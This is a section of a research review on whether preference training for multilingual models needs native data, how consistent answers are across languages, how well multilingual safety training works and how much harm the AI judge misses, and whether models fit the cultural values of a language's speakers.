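### Does preference training need native data?

Dang and colleagues call multilingual preference data "necessary" for aligning multilingual models. But their RLOO runs used only prompts in each language and a reward model that could score the answers, which suggests a weaker requirement.

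Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested that possibility in *CroCo*. Their reward model was trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual language model. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had two models write 64 answers to each prompt. DPO then used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. The method only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly within a language, so it doesn't matter if scores run lower in Danish than in English.

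With a Qwen model as judge, both trained models beat their original versions in all seven languages. With Mistral's Magistral as judge, the larger model still won in every language, but Tiny Aya won slightly less than half of its comparisons in Danish and English. Zhang and colleagues trust the Qwen judge more because it was more accurate on a multilingual benchmark (90.8% against 78.9%). But their reward model was also built on Qwen, so a shared bias toward certain answers may have widened the margins. Fine-tuning on translated answers did much worse than DPO and lowered Tiny Aya's scores on standard tests by up to 11.3 points.

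RLOO's advantage over DPO in the Aya 23 experiments may have come mostly from which model wrote the answers. DPO was trained on other models' answers, while RLOO was trained on the model's own. *CroCo* later found that DPO helped less when the answers came from other models, and that online training was no better than offline training on the model's own earlier answers.

Samuel and colleagues tested fluency by asking five native Norwegian speakers to compare models' answers to 100 prompts. They started with a model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, then trained one copy on its own answers through online reinforcement learning and another on machine-translated answers. The first copy had a win rate of 67.5% against the second, counting ties as half, and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo, the model that had judged its answers during training. Across eight judge models, a judge's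 fluency in Norwegian had almost no correlation with the fluency of the model it helped to train.

Their explanation is that a fluent model trained only on its own answers has no clumsy text to imitate. Training on as few as 1,000 translated examples before the reinforcement learning lowered an automatic fluency score from 94.2% to 91.0%. The approach is promising for languages that lack preference data, but it requires enough native text to make the model fluent first.

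Many models may not meet that condition. *I play of the cello* (2026) tested whether models give a higher probability to native phrasing than to phrasing carried over from another language. They usually did in English, but often did not in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. A reward model built on such a model might miss the artefacts that Dang and colleagues wanted to remove.

A little native data can still help. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) apply the same general idea as GPO, using preferences in other languages to learn a starting point that adapts quickly. With 100 comparisons in the target language, they improved win rates by up to 33.4% over other methods. *CAPO* (2025) uses translators' corrections, treating the corrected translation as the preferred text and the raw machine output as the rejected one.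 Its preferences are therefore based on human edits, whereas Dang and colleagues relied on a reward model. Some work still uses translated comparisons, including *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), which produces them with a GPT-5 model.

Tasks with checkable answers give a cleaner measure of transfer because they need no judge. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on reasoning problems in 11 languages. Training in Spanish raised accuracy on French problems by 24.6 points, almost as much as the 25.6 from training in French. Accuracy on Swahili problems rose by 17.3 points with English training, 20.7 with an even mix of all 11 languages, and 32.2 with Swahili training. Some combinations of model and training language caused severe losses in other languages. The pattern suggests that the 23 languages of the Aya study were an easy case because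 the model could already handle all of them, though reasoning problems differ from preferences.

### The same question in two languages

A model can improve in every language and still give answers that contradict one another across languages. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues found that Aya Expanse 8B answered 59.8% of multiple-choice general knowledge questions correctly in English and 52.9% on average in other languages. They propose a method that combines a model's own probabilities across languages and uses no human preferences. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 80% in English and 40% in Swahili, and the rest to one wrong option. Multiplying each option's probabilities across the two languages gives 0.32 and 0.12, which rescale to 73% and 27%. Training then moves the model's probabilities in both languages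 towards those figures.

For Aya Expanse, this raised a consistency score from 72.2 to 77.5 but improved accuracy by only half a point in both English and the other languages, so the accuracy gap remained. In a test on English and Swahili, weighting the two languages equally raised Swahili accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered English accuracy by 4.8. When Liu and colleagues gave English much more influence over Swahili than the reverse, Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points and English accuracy held steady. That weighting makes sense for questions of anatomy or mathematics, where the English answers were more accurate. Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency could also erase differences between languages where the correct answer depends on culture.

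## Does training in a language serve the people who speak it?

A model can become more helpful in Arabic without getting any better at reflecting what Arabic speakers value. Dang and colleagues describe aligning models to diverse groups of people as a "highly related setting" to their multilingual work, and cite GPO, from Dang's other line of work, as an example. GPO's developers used only English data, even for survey answers from Egypt and Japan, and acknowledge that the choice of language may significantly affect the results.

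### One language, many groups

Aligning a model to languages and aligning it to groups are different problems because one language can have many groups of speakers, as French does in France, Québec and Senegal. Pooling all their preferences would repeat the problem with monolithic RLHF. For example, pooled Portuguese preferences would lean towards Brazil, which has about twenty times as many people as Portugal.

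A group can also use several languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes how people in the Global South often mix Hindi or Arabic with English in everyday use. A system that infers people's values from their language has no clear way to handle a message that mixes languages.

The Aya 23 experiments addressed neither difficulty. Dang and colleagues note that they did not distinguish between dialects, and that the ShareGPT prompts they translated came disproportionately from Western countries. Combining their approach with GPO's would mean collecting preferences from several groups of speakers of each language, in the words those groups use.

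### Harm that outsiders may miss

Some of Dang's colleagues at Cohere trained a model to avoid harmful answers in several languages, a task where local knowledge matters a great deal (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*). Dang is not an author, but they thank him for helpful discussions.

Paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino wrote 7,419 harmful prompts. They labelled 66% of the prompts as global harm, which people everywhere recognise, and 34% as local harm, which takes knowledge of a culture or its history to understand. In an example of local harm from the guidelines, a mother asks how to make sure her "little monkey" grows up healthy. The expression is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

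The guidelines also count a question about consuming marijuana as local, because many countries allow it. The category therefore covers insults, differences in law and prejudice against particular communities. Annotators found the distinction hard to apply, and the guidelines mention many incorrect labels. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, which may reflect differences between annotators as much as differences between languages.

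These prompts were too few for training and had no answers attached, so Aakanksha and colleagues generated more data in three steps:

1. They took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language, and Command R+ wrote variations on them.
2. Command R+ and a larger version of Aya 23 each answered the new prompts.
3. GPT-4 chose the better answer of each pair.

This produced 5,457 safety examples. In the main experiments, these made up 15% of the training data, and the rest were general comparisons. The model was an early version of Aya 23 8B, and the team tested it in the six languages it supports. That excluded Serbian and Filipino, so the study does not show whether the training helps in languages the model handles poorly.

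The general comparisons suggest that the earlier finding, in which a reward model ranked translated answers worse 91% of the time, partly reflected the weaker content of those answers. In these comparisons, the translated answers were ones that an English dataset already listed as preferred, and Command R+ wrote the alternatives directly in each language. GPT-4 chose the direct answer 80% of the time in Spanish but only 43% in Hindi. However, the judge and the prompts differed between the studies.

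### What the training achieved

Aakanksha and colleagues first tested the models on English prompts translated into the other five languages. GPT-4 rated 31.3% of the original model's answers harmful. Supervised training on the preferred answers reduced this to 13.6%. Adding DPO afterwards did not make the model any safer, with 14.2% of answers rated harmful, but it raised the win rate against the original model on general prompts from 67.4% to 71%. DPO alone did worse on both measures, with 22.4% harmful answers and a 48% win rate.

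The two stages of training also lowered the model's translation score, from 32.3 to 25.7 out of English and from 37.8 to 29.5 into English. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of translation examples in the training data, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the "minimal degradation in general performance" they report in their abstract.

On prompts native speakers wrote, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the training helps most in languages underrepresented in the model's original data. The results on their translated prompts, which are the same in every language, don't support this. Harmful answers to those prompts fell most in English (69%) and least in Hindi (43%) and French (42%). The 72.4% drop in Hindi may have come from the particular prompts its annotators wrote.

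When the training data included both kinds of harm, global harm fell by 64.3% and local harm by 59.7%. In French, however, local harm rose even though overall harm fell. Aakanksha and colleagues do not explain why.

They then trained models on one kind of harm at a time. With DPO after supervised training, using only examples of global harm cut global harm by 66.2%. Using only examples of local harm cut global harm by 77.8% and local harm by 71.1%, both larger reductions than a mixture of the two produced.

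This is the study's most surprising result, but it calls for caution. Both training sets grew from the same number of seed prompts, but Aakanksha and colleagues don't report the final size of either set, so one may have been larger. The advantage was also much smaller with supervised training alone, where local examples cut global harm by 69.5% and global examples cut it by 64.8%. They report one result for each setting, and repeating the training might give a different gap.

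However, some transfer is to be expected. Many of the local prompts express a familiar kind of harm, such as prejudice, against a group that outsiders may not know. A model that learns to handle these prompts has probably learned something about prejudice in general.

### How much harm did the judge miss?

All of these results depend on GPT-4, which rated the answers and had also chosen the preferred ones for training. To check its judgments, Aakanksha and colleagues asked native speakers to rate answers to a sample of global and local prompts in the six languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

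| Model | Harmful, GPT-4 | Harmful, native speakers | Agreement | Harm GPT-4 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% | 52% |
| Supervised training | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% | 64% |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 53% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% | 60% |

GPT-4 missed about half of the original model's answers that native speakers rated harmful. The native speakers rated 56.7% of answers harmful, 25.9 points more than GPT-4 did, and the two disagreed on 33.2% of answers. These figures imply that only the native speakers saw harm in about 29.6% of answers, and only GPT-4 did in about 3.6%. The results are approximate because GPT-4's rates are averages over several samples.

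After both stages of training, harmful answers fell by 46% according to native speakers and by 53% according to GPT-4. But native speakers still found harm in nearly a third of the answers, and they preferred the supervised model on this measure.

Aakanksha and colleagues are too generous in calling the agreement high and taking it as support for using GPT-4. When most answers are harmless, judges often agree by chance. Two judges who rated at random, at the rates in the last row, would agree 64% of the time. Training also raised the share of harm that GPT-4 missed. This makes sense if training removes the kinds of harm that GPT-4 recognises and leaves the others.

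GPT-4 may have missed specifically local meanings, or the native speakers may have applied a stricter standard to every answer. The published figures don't show which, because they combine both kinds of harm and all six languages. A breakdown by type of harm would help to settle this.

In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described a joint government exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. It tested two open-weight models in ten languages, produced 6,000 new translated prompts, and aimed in part to compare a model judge's ratings with human evaluation. Translating one set of prompts makes results comparable across languages, but it will tend to leave out harms that arise only in one place.

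### Why the safety gap persists

In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Dang and his co-authors blame the divide on a vicious cycle. Languages with little good data get weaker models. Developers increasingly use models to write training data and judge answers, so a model's weakness in a language makes it harder to improve the next model in that language. The same could happen with safety, as the judge in the Prism study illustrates, because training cannot reliably remove harm that the judge overlooks.

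They argue that people who use less-supported languages are more exposed to harmful or unreliable answers, and that the gap also puts everyone else at risk because safeguards that work in English can fail in those languages. They recommend that policymakers support the creation of multilingual datasets, more transparency about how models perform across languages, and research on languages beyond the dominant few.

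Research on safety has the same imbalance. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a significant and growing gap between English and other languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* says that when companies do invest in other languages, safety work often comes later, uses translated data, and involves fewer raters and less adversarial testing. These sources are not fully independent. Cohere, which sells multilingual models, employed several of the researchers behind the first two, and the third cites both groups' work.

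The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also reports emerging evidence that safety declines outside English, but says the cause is unclear (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). The model may be less safe in other languages, or the filters around it may fail to recognise harmful text. More preference training would address the first problem but would not fix the filters. The forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

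### Does language ability bring cultural fit?

Avoiding harm is only one part of serving a population. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. They asked models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine how a group of people would respond to topics such as work, family and religion. They then compared the share of imagined responses in favour of each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and a related European survey.

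The link between language ability and cultural fit depended on which company made the model. Among Google's Gemma models, better language ability went with a better cultural fit in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, the link was positive in English, absent in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only up to a certain point, but with three models from each company, the evidence for any such pattern is thin.

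Their results on American bias also varied by language. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. It is therefore too simple to say that models are generally biased toward American values, at least in these languages.

The best predictor of cultural fit was how consistently a model answered repeated questions on the same topic. This is probably partly a statistical effect, because random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with the survey even if the answers are right on average. Rystrøm and colleagues recognise that a model may therefore appear to improve just by becoming more consistent.

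Later studies differ on how much the language of a prompt matters. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used 259 questions from the World Values Survey and found that language can significantly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese and found some shifts in values for GPT and DeepSeek models, but no significant difference for most models and values. The models may have a common cultural profile in both languages, or the test may have been too small to detect the differences.

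Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a broader comparison with four recent models. They asked each model 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. The baseline was the model's answer in English with no country mentioned. They then measured how much closer the model's answers came to local people's answers when they changed only the language, and when they also mentioned the country.

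Suppose 70% of people in a country would answer yes to a question. A model that says no is 0.7 away from them, and one that says yes is 0.3 away, so switching from no to yes scores 0.4. The table gives the average score, and a negative score means the model moved further away from people in that country.

| Model | Language only | User's country named | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
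|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language changed the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average. But the shifts towards local views and away from them nearly cancelled out, or left the answers slightly further from those views. Language can therefore affect a model's answers without bringing them closer to local views, which may explain some of the disagreement between the earlier studies.

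Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, and for Claude it tied for best. Even then, GPT-5.4's distance from local answers fell by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, since a single answer cannot match a population of people who disagree with each other. In the example above, even the best possible answer is 0.3 away. Gemini's score leaves out the 21% of questions on which it hedged or refused.

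The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. The models may have learned the best-known differences between countries and little else.

Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether a model should change its views with the language. A prompt in Spanish could come from Mexico, Argentina or a student in London, and a model that guesses the user's background may stereotype them. Giving the same answer in every language avoids that, but it leaves everyone with the model's default values. Naming the country removes some of the uncertainty, but people who live there still disagree with each other.

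Cultural knowledge is easier to test because the answers can be right or wrong. *MSQA* (2026) tests 21 leading models on 1,064 questions that its developers sourced in 11 language groups rather than translated from English. Models that did well across languages could still be much weaker on local culture, and they were often confident about subjects on which they lacked knowledge. Letting them look up information helped only unevenly and to a limited extent with obscure facts. *CultureScope* (2025) similarly found that, for Spanish and Chinese culture, language ability was not enough and longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge.
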